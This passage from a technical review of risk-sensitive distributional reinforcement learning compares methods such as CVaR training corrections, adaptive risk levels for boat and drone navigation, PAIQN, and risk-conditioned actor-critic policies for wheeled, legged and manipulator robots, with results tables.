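If the training targets also use CVaR, as Dabney and colleagues' did in the Atari games, then at α = 0.5 the network learns that A follows X, and the agent correctly takes X. However, α can no longer be changed without retraining, and the method does not work in general. Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this kind of training can miss both the best static CVaR and the best nested CVaR.

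Their counterexamples work with these numbers. An agent with α = 0.4 first receives 100 or 0 at even odds. If it gets 0, it can take 1 for sure or gamble on 100 or 0 at the same odds. At that point the worst 40% of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the agent takes the 1, and the CVaR of its total return is 1. If it gambled instead, the total would be 0 only a quarter of the time, and the CVaR would be 37.5.

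The result is not the best nested policy either. Suppose the agent must choose at the start between a certain 1 and the two chances in a row. A nested calculation gives the two chances a value of 0, so the best nested policy takes the 1. The trained network predicts the full distribution of the total, which has a CVaR of 37.5, so the agent takes the chances, as Gagne and Dayan's fixed agent does.

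Lim and Malik's correction uses the moving target b from the running-total method. The agent chooses its first action by CVaR and sets b to the α-quantile of that action's return. It then updates b after each reward and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below b. The algorithm uses the same rule to choose the next action in the training targets. In the example, b starts at 100 and is still 100 after a first result of 0. Taking the 1 leaves a shortfall of 99, while gambling leaves an average shortfall of 50, so the agent gambles.

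The network needs less data because it stores one distribution for each state and action, rather than a separate one for each possible target as well. As a result, however, the theory covers only tasks where the best policy depends on the current state alone. For those tasks, Lim and Malik proved that their update leaves the correct distribution unchanged under some further conditions, but they did not prove that training reaches it.

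They compared the two rules in three settings. In the simplest, the agent chooses three times in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Because independent risks partly cancel, the riskier reward is the best choice for the whole return at any α above roughly 0.6. An agent that ignores past reward still chooses the safer one in the last step for α up to roughly 0.8. The corrected agent had a higher CVaR at every level tested.

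The second setting was deciding when to exercise stock options on ten large American companies. Agents trained on simulated prices based on 2005–2015, and testing included real prices from 2016–2019. The correction helped most at low α. The third setting was the Atari game Asterix at α = 0.25, where the uncorrected agent had a worse mean and CVaR than a risk-neutral one after 30 million steps. In a 2018 study, however, risk-averse training had raised scores on the same game. The two studies differ in training time and in how they measure the return, and the newer one used only three training runs per method.

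Applying the correction at decision time cannot fix a risk-neutral network. In the choice between X and Y, such a network still predicts 12 or 0 after X, so the agent takes Y before the target has any effect. Lim and Malik trained a separate policy for each α, which again requires storing all of them.

### Setting the level from distance or uncertainty

Researchers working on navigation have mostly accepted the mismatch and focused on choosing α automatically. In *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, McConnell and Englot (2023) trained an IQN to steer a simulated boat through obstacles and unknown currents. The boat gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision. Training is risk-neutral. At test time, α is the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by the sensor's range of 10 metres, or 1 if the sensor detects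 nothing. At 3 metres from an obstacle, the agent therefore chooses actions based only on the worst 30% of their predicted returns.

Lin and colleagues reported that this rule raised the success rate. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied it to several boats at once, and its advantage over a risk-neutral IQN grew as the water became more crowded.

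Distance is a poor guide when the danger is something else, such as a current. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2023) sets the risk level α from the predicted return distribution instead. Its system, ART-IQN, measures the spread of the lower half of the predicted returns as their average squared distance from the median. α falls when this spread grows from one step to the next and rises when it shrinks, staying between 0.1 and 1. The changes add up over a flight, so α depends only on how the spread at a given moment compares with the spread at the start.

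The test vehicle was a 27-gram drone with four laser sensors, which detect obstacles only straight ahead, behind and to the sides. α took a new random value in each training episode, so the network learned from both cautious and bold flights. But the network did not receive α as an input, so its prediction for an action is the same at every risk level. The table shows results from 100 simulated rooms with 12 obstacles each.

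| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Flight time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 |
| IQN, α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 |
| IQN, α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 |
| IQN, α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 |
| ART-IQN | 70% | 15% | 11.8 |

ART-IQN succeeded in only three more rooms than the best fixed risk level. Its clearer advantage is that it collided about as rarely as the most cautious setting but took a third less time. In 15 flights with a real drone, neither ART-IQN nor the fixed α = 0.1 version collided, while the risk-neutral version collided five times. ART-IQN was again faster than the α = 0.1 version. Fifteen flights without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 18%.

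All versions got stuck in a U-shaped obstacle, probably because such shapes were rare in training. The predicted spread reflects randomness learned in training, so it may not widen when the drone meets something new. The designer also has to choose how strongly α responds to the spread. Because the spread is a squared distance, doubling all rewards quadruples it, and a setting that suits one task may be wrong for another.

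### Guarding against many quantile weightings

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) criticize both fixed and automatic risk levels in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. They argue that a fixed α cannot suit every situation on a route, and that an automatic one depends on a hand-made rule and on sensors that may miss the danger. CVaR also discards everything the network has learned about outcomes above the α-quantile. If α stays constant within each training episode, the agent does not practice with a risk attitude that changes during the route.

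Their method, preference-augmented IQN (PAIQN), describes an attitude by a weight for each of many evenly spaced quantiles. Training works as follows:

1. At each decision, the algorithm draws random weights that mostly fall on a few quantiles, and blends them with equal weights.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted average, apart from some completely random actions for exploration.
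3. The algorithm draws new weights to choose the next action in the training target, then trains the network by ordinary quantile regression.
4. The share of the random weights in the blend shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

Because of the last step, the network eventually learns risk-neutral values, and Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error. The mismatch between the predicted choices and the agent's later choices therefore remains. In the choice between X and Y, PAIQN would also learn to predict that B follows X.

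The random weights also fade quickly. With the published settings, their share falls below 100% after about 5,000 steps and reaches 5% after 100,000. If training on the marine task lasts 3 million steps, as it did for Lin and colleagues, the weights are strongest while more than 98% of the agent's actions are random anyway. Zhang and colleagues also found that the starting strength of the weights hardly affected the results. It is therefore unclear how much of PAIQN's improvement comes from practice with different attitudes.

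To choose an action, the trained agent queries 64 evenly spaced quantiles of each action's return distribution. For each action, it finds the weights on these returns that give the lowest average while keeping the relative entropy from equal weights within a fixed radius. Each return's weight is proportional to exp(β × return), where β is the negative number that makes the relative entropy equal to the radius. The agent then takes the action with the highest worst-case average. The search adds about 12 milliseconds per decision.

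This worst-case average is the EVaR of the predicted returns at the level α for which −log α equals the radius. The marine experiments used a radius of 0.005, so α is 0.995. For a small radius, the EVaR is roughly the mean minus the standard deviation times the square root of twice the radius. Here that means subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation, so option B would be worth 5.40 instead of 6. At this radius, the rule takes the worst case over many weightings, but all of them are close to risk-neutral.

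The marine task was the one from Lin and colleagues, with 150 random layouts at each difficulty level. PAIQN with worst-case weights reached the goal in 97.3% of the easy layouts and 90.0% of the medium ones, and collided in the rest. Leaving the area counts as a collision. The table gives the results for the hard level, which has 8 whirlpools and 10 obstacles.

| Rule when acting | Success, ordinary IQN | Success, PAIQN | Collisions, PAIQN |
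|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 17.3% | 8.7% | 90.7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 43.3% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.75 | 67.3% | 81.3% | 18.0% |
| Mean (α = 1) | 73.3% | 82.7% | 18.0% |
| α from distance | 74.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| α from predicted spread (ART-IQN) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Worst-case weights | not reported | 86.7% | 13.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from training. With both networks acting on the mean, PAIQN succeeds 9.4 percentage points more often than ordinary IQN. The worst-case weights add another 4 points, or six layouts, which could be partly luck. There is no test of these weights on an ordinary IQN, so we also cannot tell whether they depend on PAIQN's training. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results in the same hard setting from another change to IQN's training, both with and without the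 distance rule.

Adjusting risk attitude at decision time can make an agent perform worse. At α = 0.25, the boat fails most of the time, even on the easy level, although considering only the worst quarter of outcomes should reduce collisions. On that level, the few successful trips with ordinary IQN took 83 seconds on average, compared with 35 for the risk-neutral version. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the information that CVaR discards. The mismatch could also contribute, since a boat whose return estimates assume bolder steering later may avoid useful routes. The drone did much better at α = 0.25, perhaps because its training included low values of α, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

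Zhang and colleagues also tested a simulated indoor drone in 300 rooms.

| Rule when acting | IQN: success / collisions | PAIQN: success / collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed α (0.5 for IQN, 1 for PAIQN) | 70.2% / 6.2% | 84.0% / 7.5% |
| α from predicted spread | 68.7% / 6.0% | 84.0% / 7.3% |
| α from distance | 63.3% / 8.0% | 75.7% / 5.2% |
| Worst-case weights | not reported | 84.3% / 7.0% |

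The worst-case weights gave the highest success rate, but an operator who cares most about collisions would choose the distance rule with PAIQN. The radius here was only 0.0001, which lowers each value by about 1.4% of a standard deviation, so a result almost the same as for α = 1 is not surprising. Zhang and colleagues picked both radii on separate validation layouts, so their method also needs a number set by hand for each task. They have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

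### Evaluating a new reward and a new attitude together

An IQN learns returns, so a change in the reward makes its predictions useless. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, remove this limit by learning where a policy might go instead of how much reward it might collect. For each possible course of events, they consider the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later visits discounted. The distributional successor measure gives the probability of each such pattern of visits. Once the agent has learned it, the return for any reward function follows directly:

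return = (average reward over the visited states) / (1 − γ)

One illustration is a T-shaped maze in which a policy turns right with probability 1/2, left with probability 1/3 and back with probability 1/6. Suppose the rewards make these three paths worth 12, 0 and 3. The mean return is 6.5 and the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1. If new rewards make them worth 4, 12 and 3, the mean is still 6.5, but the CVaR rises to 3.67. The agent can compute the mean and the CVaR in both cases without further training. An ordinary successor representation averages the three paths into one pattern, so it gives the mean in both cases but not the CVaR.

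The measure follows a version of the distributional Bellman equation in which the current state replaces the reward. Wiltzer and colleagues approximate it with a set of generative models, each of which produces states that the agent might visit in one possible future. They train the models together so that the set covers different futures. The method requires the reward to depend only on the state, because a random reward can be linked to the path in ways that cannot be recovered from the states visited.

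The experiments used a pendulum and a windy grid where gusts push the agent into corners. The method's predicted return distributions were much closer to the true ones than those from a learned simulator, whose errors accumulated over long runs. The grid experiments also compared two policies on two rewards not used in training. The method ranked the policies correctly by both mean and CVaR at α = 0.4, including in one case where the two criteria favoured different policies.

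An agent can avoid the mismatch by choosing between whole policies, because the measure describes what a given policy really does. Suppose the agent has stored a neutral policy that takes X and then B, and a cautious one that takes X and then A. Their CVaRs at α = 0.5 are 0 and 5, so the agent follows the cautious policy and gets 5, whereas the adjusted IQN got 4. But this method only evaluates stored policies, so if none of them takes X and then A, the agent cannot find that plan by changing α.

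## Giving the risk level to the policy as an input

A policy network can act cautiously or boldly on request if it receives the desired risk level as an input and trains on many levels. The developer then stores only one policy, and the user can change the level without retraining. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, by Jinyoung Choi and co-authors, applied this idea in 2021 to a wheeled robot that drives around obstacles. Researchers have since applied the idea to walking robots and robot arms. The language model by Liu, Wu and colleagues that turns α into blending weights is another example.

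### Why continuous actions need a policy network

An IQN estimates the return distribution of every available action and picks the best. Choi's robot has infinitely many actions because it can choose any forward speed between −0.2 and 0.6 metres per second and any turning speed up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. Limiting each speed to 21 values would leave 441 actions, which a network could still evaluate. With 21 values for each number, a robot arm on wheels that needs eight numbers per action would have about 38 billion actions, which is too many to evaluate.

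Actor-critic methods avoid this search by using two networks. The critic predicts the return of an action, and the actor is the policy, which outputs an action directly. During training, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the action would change the critic's prediction, then adjusts the actor so that its actions raise that prediction. In use, the robot runs only the actor.

A user therefore can't change the robot's behaviour by averaging the critic's quantiles differently. An earlier method, distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), trains a separate actor for each risk level. Choi's version, RC-DSAC, instead gives the risk level to both the actor and the critic as an input.

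Giving the risk level to the critic also corrects the predictions that caused the adjusted IQN's errors. In the earlier example, action Y gives 4 and action X leads to a choice between options A and B. The critic can learn that A follows X at α = 0.5 and that B follows X at α = 1, so the agent correctly takes X at both levels.

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, had already made this argument and trained one actor and one critic with α as an input. The claim in the RC-DSAC paper that earlier methods learned only one risk measure at a time is therefore not quite right. Tang and his co-authors' critic is simpler, as it predicts only a mean and a variance and treats returns as normally distributed. For such returns, with φ as the standard normal density and Φ as its cumulative distribution, CVaR is:

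mean − standard deviation × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

The multiplier appears in the paper as φ(α)/Φ(α). If the experiments used that formula, inputs from 0 to 1 corresponded to true CVaR levels of only 0.5 to 0.84. Lower inputs still led to fewer collisions and longer waits in simulated left turns and highway merges.

### How RC-DSAC trains

The training procedure repeats four steps:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws α evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps it until the episode ends. The actor receives this α along with the sensor readings.
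2. The algorithm takes a batch of past steps from memory and assigns an α to each.
3. It trains the critic by quantile regression, as in IQN. The target is the reward plus the discounted return that the critic predicts for the next action, which the actor chooses at the same α.
4. It adjusts the actor so that its action has a higher CVaR at that α, according to the critic.

RC-DSAC also gives the actor a bonus for varying its actions, which encourages exploration.

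In step 2, the "stored" variant reuses the α from the original episode, while the "resampling" variant draws a new one. Resampling is valid because the result of turning left doesn't depend on the risk level that led the robot to do so. A single experience can therefore train the networks at every level.

Besides CVaR, Choi and his co-authors trained agents with a power-law measure that puts weight m(1 − τ)^(m−1) on quantile τ. When m is a whole number, the measure equals the expected value of the lowest of m independent returns. Option B, which pays 12 or 0 at even odds, is worth 6 at m = 1, 3 at m = 2 and 1.5 at m = 3. Unlike CVaR, this measure always gives good outcomes some weight.

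Both measures apply to the discounted return from the current moment. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every 0.15 seconds, rewards count mainly over the next 15 seconds or so. Setting α = 0.25 therefore protects against the worst quarter of outcomes in that time, rather than the worst quarter of whole trips. The agent also reapplies the same α in every state, so it may miss the policy with the best static CVaR, as in Lim and Malik's counterexamples.

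### Results in simulation and in an office

The robot follows a series of waypoints. It measures the distance to obstacles within 3 metres and receives its own speed and the position of the next two waypoints. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.02 for each step. It also gains points for driving towards the next waypoint, with a bonus for driving straight.

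Choi and colleagues compared RC-DSAC with DSAC, ordinary risk-neutral soft actor-critic (SAC), and RCWR, a risk-neutral method that takes the size of the collision penalty as an input. They used two limited sensors. The "narrow" one covers slightly less than 90 degrees in front, and the "sparse" one takes a reading every 20 degrees all around. The table gives averages per 1,000-step episode, over 500 episodes in 50 new environments. RC-DSAC used resampling.

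| Agent | Narrow: collisions | Narrow: reward | Sparse: collisions | Sparse: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 403.9 | 0.19 | 487.8 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451.3 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452.0 | 0.42 | 507.6 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15 | 458.8 | 0.55 | 505.2 |
| RC-DSAC, m = 3 | 0.50 | 509.4 | 0.21 | 473.4 |
| RC-DSAC, m = 2 | 0.58 | 514.7 | 0.21 | 482.2 |
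| RC-DSAC, m = 1.5 | 0.68 | 506.7 | 0.23 | 488.3 |
| DSAC, average of four agents | 0.91 | 425.0 | 0.68 | 492.9 |
| RCWR, double penalty | 1.58 | 488.2 | 0.81 | 506.1 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 476.7 | 1.62 | 491.8 |

With the sparse sensor, the CVaR agent collided about a third as often at α = 0.25 as at α = 1 and earned only 3% less reward. With the narrow sensor, it collided slightly more often at α = 0.25 than at α = 0.5, although this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

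Risk aversion explains only part of the improvement over SAC. At α = 1, RC-DSAC is risk-neutral, like SAC, but with the sparse sensor it had about a third as many collisions. Some of the benefit must therefore come from learning distributions or from training on many risk levels. Resampling the risk level also seems to matter, because at α = 1 the variant that stored it had 1.00 collisions, compared with 0.55 for the variant that resampled it.

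The comparison with DSAC is the most relevant to a developer deciding between one policy and several. At the four settings for which Choi and his co-authors trained DSAC agents, RC-DSAC had fewer collisions than DSAC with both sensors, averaging 0.64 with the narrow one and 0.26 with the sparse one. Its reward was higher with the narrow sensor and about the same with the sparse one. RC-DSAC needed two training runs per sensor, one for each risk measure, while DSAC needed four. However, the researchers trained only one agent per risk measure and variant, so chance variation in training could account for some of these differences.

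The narrow-sensor agents then drove a real robot through an office, with one run in each direction along a 53.7-metre course. SAC collided five times in its two runs. The DSAC agents had no collisions in eight runs, and RC-DSAC had two in eight, both at less cautious settings. Eight runs are too few to show whether DSAC or RC-DSAC is safer. Changing RC-DSAC's risk input from α = 0.25 to α = 0.75 did not change its average time of 110.5 seconds, while the DSAC agents trained separately for those levels took 134.5 and 109 seconds.

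### From one number to a family of risk measures

An RC-DSAC network takes the parameter of only one risk formula as input, so a developer who wants to offer both CVaR and the median needs two networks. *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Park and Woo, 2024) removes this limit by making the whole weighting of the quantiles an input.

The risk measure is weighted value-at-risk, the general form of a weighted average of quantiles. The weights can follow any non-negative curve with an average of 1, or fall entirely on a single quantile such as the median. The family includes CVaR, the power-law measure and Wang's measure. It excludes variance penalties and the entropic value, because their weights on quantiles depend on the returns themselves.

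In the GRIPS system, an encoder network compresses each weighting into a short list of numbers between 0 and 1, which both the actor and the critic receive. A decoder turns the list back into a weighting. Training also spreads the lists evenly over the possible values, so a randomly drawn list gives a usable risk measure. When the agent is in use, the encoder converts the user's chosen risk measure into a list.

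Another number, the average quantile level that a measure uses, controls optimism. It is 0.5 for the mean, 0.25 for CVaR at α = 0.5 and 0.875 for a measure that counts only the best quarter of outcomes. During training, GRIPS draws this number uniformly between 0 and a cut-off, and the rest of the list at random. The cut-off excludes very optimistic measures, which can make training unstable. GRIPS draws one measure to collect an episode and new ones to learn from it, similar to resampling in RC-DSAC.

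A network that predicts quantiles can also wrongly predict a lower return at τ = 0.6 than at τ = 0.5. This distorts any risk measure that weights those quantiles differently. GRIPS prevents this error by building its predictions only from functions that increase with τ. In a one-step test task, the best action was −1 for the worst case, 0 for CVaR at α = 0.5 and 1 for the mean. Without the constraint, the agent came close to the right action only for the mean.

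Yoo and colleagues compared GRIPS with IQN-style agents trained separately for each risk measure, and scored every agent by that measure. GRIPS scored 3.9% to 54% higher in a simulated stock market with low volatility, and 16% to 54% higher in a driving simulator. In a more volatile simulated market, its results ranged from 7% lower to 47% higher, excluding CVaR at α = 0.5, where the IQN score was an outlier.

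These gains are surprising, since the separate agents had only one objective to learn. Yoo et al. suggest that an agent explores more when its risk measure keeps changing. They tested this on three simulated walking robots with random noise in the rewards. Both GRIPS and RC-DSAC scored about 24% lower than the separate agents on HalfCheetah, where exploration matters least, and about 53% higher on Walker2d, where it matters most. This fits the explanation, but the robots differ in other ways too. The similarity between GRIPS's and RC-DSAC's scores also suggests that a wider family of risk measures gives the user more choice without improving performance on any one of them.

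### Walking robots

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their algorithm, distributional PPO (DPPO), extends PPO with a critic that predicts quantiles. The policy takes a Wang shift c as an input, and c varied between −1.5 (cautious) and 1.5 (bold) during training.

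DPPO judges an action by the reward that follows plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state:

r + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)

V_c is the weighted average of the critic's quantiles under the shift c. Because training takes an ordinary average of the results over many tries, this formula adds no penalty for a gamble that ends before the next state. An agent choosing between immediate payments from option A and option B would therefore learn to take B at every c. DPPO does make a robot cautious about states where danger still lies ahead, such as the edge of a high step.

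On a simulated obstacle course, the agent with the cautious setting walked slowly and descended steep stairs safely every time, but did not attempt to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into a pit. With the bold setting, it attempted every obstacle and usually got over the barrier, but it also usually fell on the stairs.

Schneider and colleagues then had the real robot try to climb two steps of different heights. The published percentages correspond to eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one.

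| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, c = −1.5 | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral, c = 0 | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Bold, c = +1.5 | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

On the higher step, which the robot never climbed, caution prevented most failed attempts. On the lower step, the bold setting had the fewest failures, perhaps because a hesitant attempt is more likely to fail than a determined one. An operator therefore can't assume that the most cautious setting is the safest.

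The team also tried to produce different risk attitudes by changing the reward for ordinary PPO. One version multiplied the reward for following the speed command by a factor between 0 and 2, and at 0 the robot stopped walking. DPPO with Wang's measure earned higher returns than both these versions and DPPO with CVaR, though each result comes from a single training run.

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) went back to storing separate policies. They argue that training on the tail alone makes an agent learn too little from its successes. Their algorithm maximizes the mean return while requiring CVaR to stay above a threshold. The threshold follows the α-quantile of recent returns, which CVaR cannot exceed, so the requirement is almost never met and the algorithm keeps improving both the tail and the mean.

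One study trained a separate policy for each risk level α for Unitree's Go2 robot. After each test episode, a bandit algorithm chose among the policies based on the returns so far, and it found the best one for unknown terrain within two minutes. In unfamiliar conditions, the approach had nearly twice the mean and tail performance of ordinary PPO. Training took only about 15 minutes, so keeping several policies was practical. However, the bandit picks the level with the highest average return, which helps the robot adapt to new terrain but does not let a user choose the risk level.

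### A robot arm with a camera

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used DPPO to train a simulated Toyota robot with an arm on a moving base. The robot had to reach targets among moving obstacles or pick up a cube. Training directly on camera images failed, so they first trained a teacher policy with exact information about the surroundings, then trained a student policy to copy the teacher's actions from depth images. Both policies took the risk level as an input.

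The student kept much of the teacher's response to risk. In a difficult version of the cube task, cautious settings did better in the worst 20% of 800 attempts. Bold settings had a higher average return because the robot grasped the cube sooner, though sometimes poorly.

The critic in this system does not receive the risk level, so it predicts a mixture of what cautious and bold policies would achieve from the same state. A cautious actor therefore learns from predictions that partly assume bold behaviour later. This brings back some of the mismatch that RC-DSAC avoids.

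### Weaknesses of a shared policy

One network has to divide its capacity and training among all risk levels. If α is sampled uniformly between 0 and 1, only a tenth of training episodes fall within 0.05 of a given middle level, so the network must generalize from the rest. This may explain the worse result on HalfCheetah. Groom and colleagues also found that their policy at the neutral setting differed from one trained only at that setting, because training at the other settings had changed which situations came up. RC-DSAC's results against DSAC show that sharing a network across levels does not always hurt performance, and resampling reduces the problem by using each experience at many levels.

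Performance is least reliable near the ends of the training range. At c = −1 and c = +1, the limits of their range, Groom and his colleagues' policies showed less of the intended sensitivity to risk. Their CVaR policies trained on α from 0.01 to 1 but performed very badly below 0.05. Only about 4% of training draws fell in that region, and at α = 0.05 the calculation used only 10 of the critic's 200 quantiles. Schneider and his co-authors, by contrast, report that ANYmal's behaviour stayed stable and became more extreme when c went beyond ±1.5. A developer can't assume that either result will hold for a new robot, so it is safer to train on a wider range than users will need.

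A network may also largely ignore the risk level, especially if the best action is the same at most levels. With the sparse sensor, RC-DSAC's power-law agent had between 0.17 and 0.23 collisions at every setting, partly because the settings are close together. For normally distributed returns, moving from m = 2 to m = 3 lowers a value by 0.28 standard deviations, while moving from α = 1 to α = 0.25 lowers it by 1.27. RC-DSAC makes the input harder to ignore by turning α into 64 cosine values, as IQN does with τ, and using them to scale the features that the network computes from its observations. Developers can check how much the risk level affects a network's actions by giving it the same observations at different levels and comparing what it does.

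Zhang and colleagues' objection to a fixed risk level also applies to RC-DSAC. Its training never changes α during an episode, although a robot might need more caution as it enters a crowd. Zhang and colleagues did not test RC-DSAC, and their IQN baseline did not take α as an input, so their experiments do not show how serious this problem is.

Resampling partly addresses the objection. Suppose a robot at α = 1 drives fast towards a corner and its operator then sets α to 0.25. The robot would rarely have approached a corner at that speed in cautious training episodes. But resampling also trains the cautious setting on situations from bold episodes, so the actor can learn to brake there. DPPO lacks this advantage because it trains each risk level only on recent actions taken at that level.

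The critic's prediction at each α assumes that α will stay the same, so resampling does not prepare the agent for a later change. An agent at α = 0.5 takes X over Y because it expects to choose the safe option A next. If the operator raises α to 1 before that choice, the agent takes B instead. Judged at α = 0.5, X followed by B has a CVaR of 0, worse than the 4 from Y. A developer could redraw α at random moments within training episodes so that the critic's predictions include such changes, but the agent would be prepared only for changes about as frequent as those in training.
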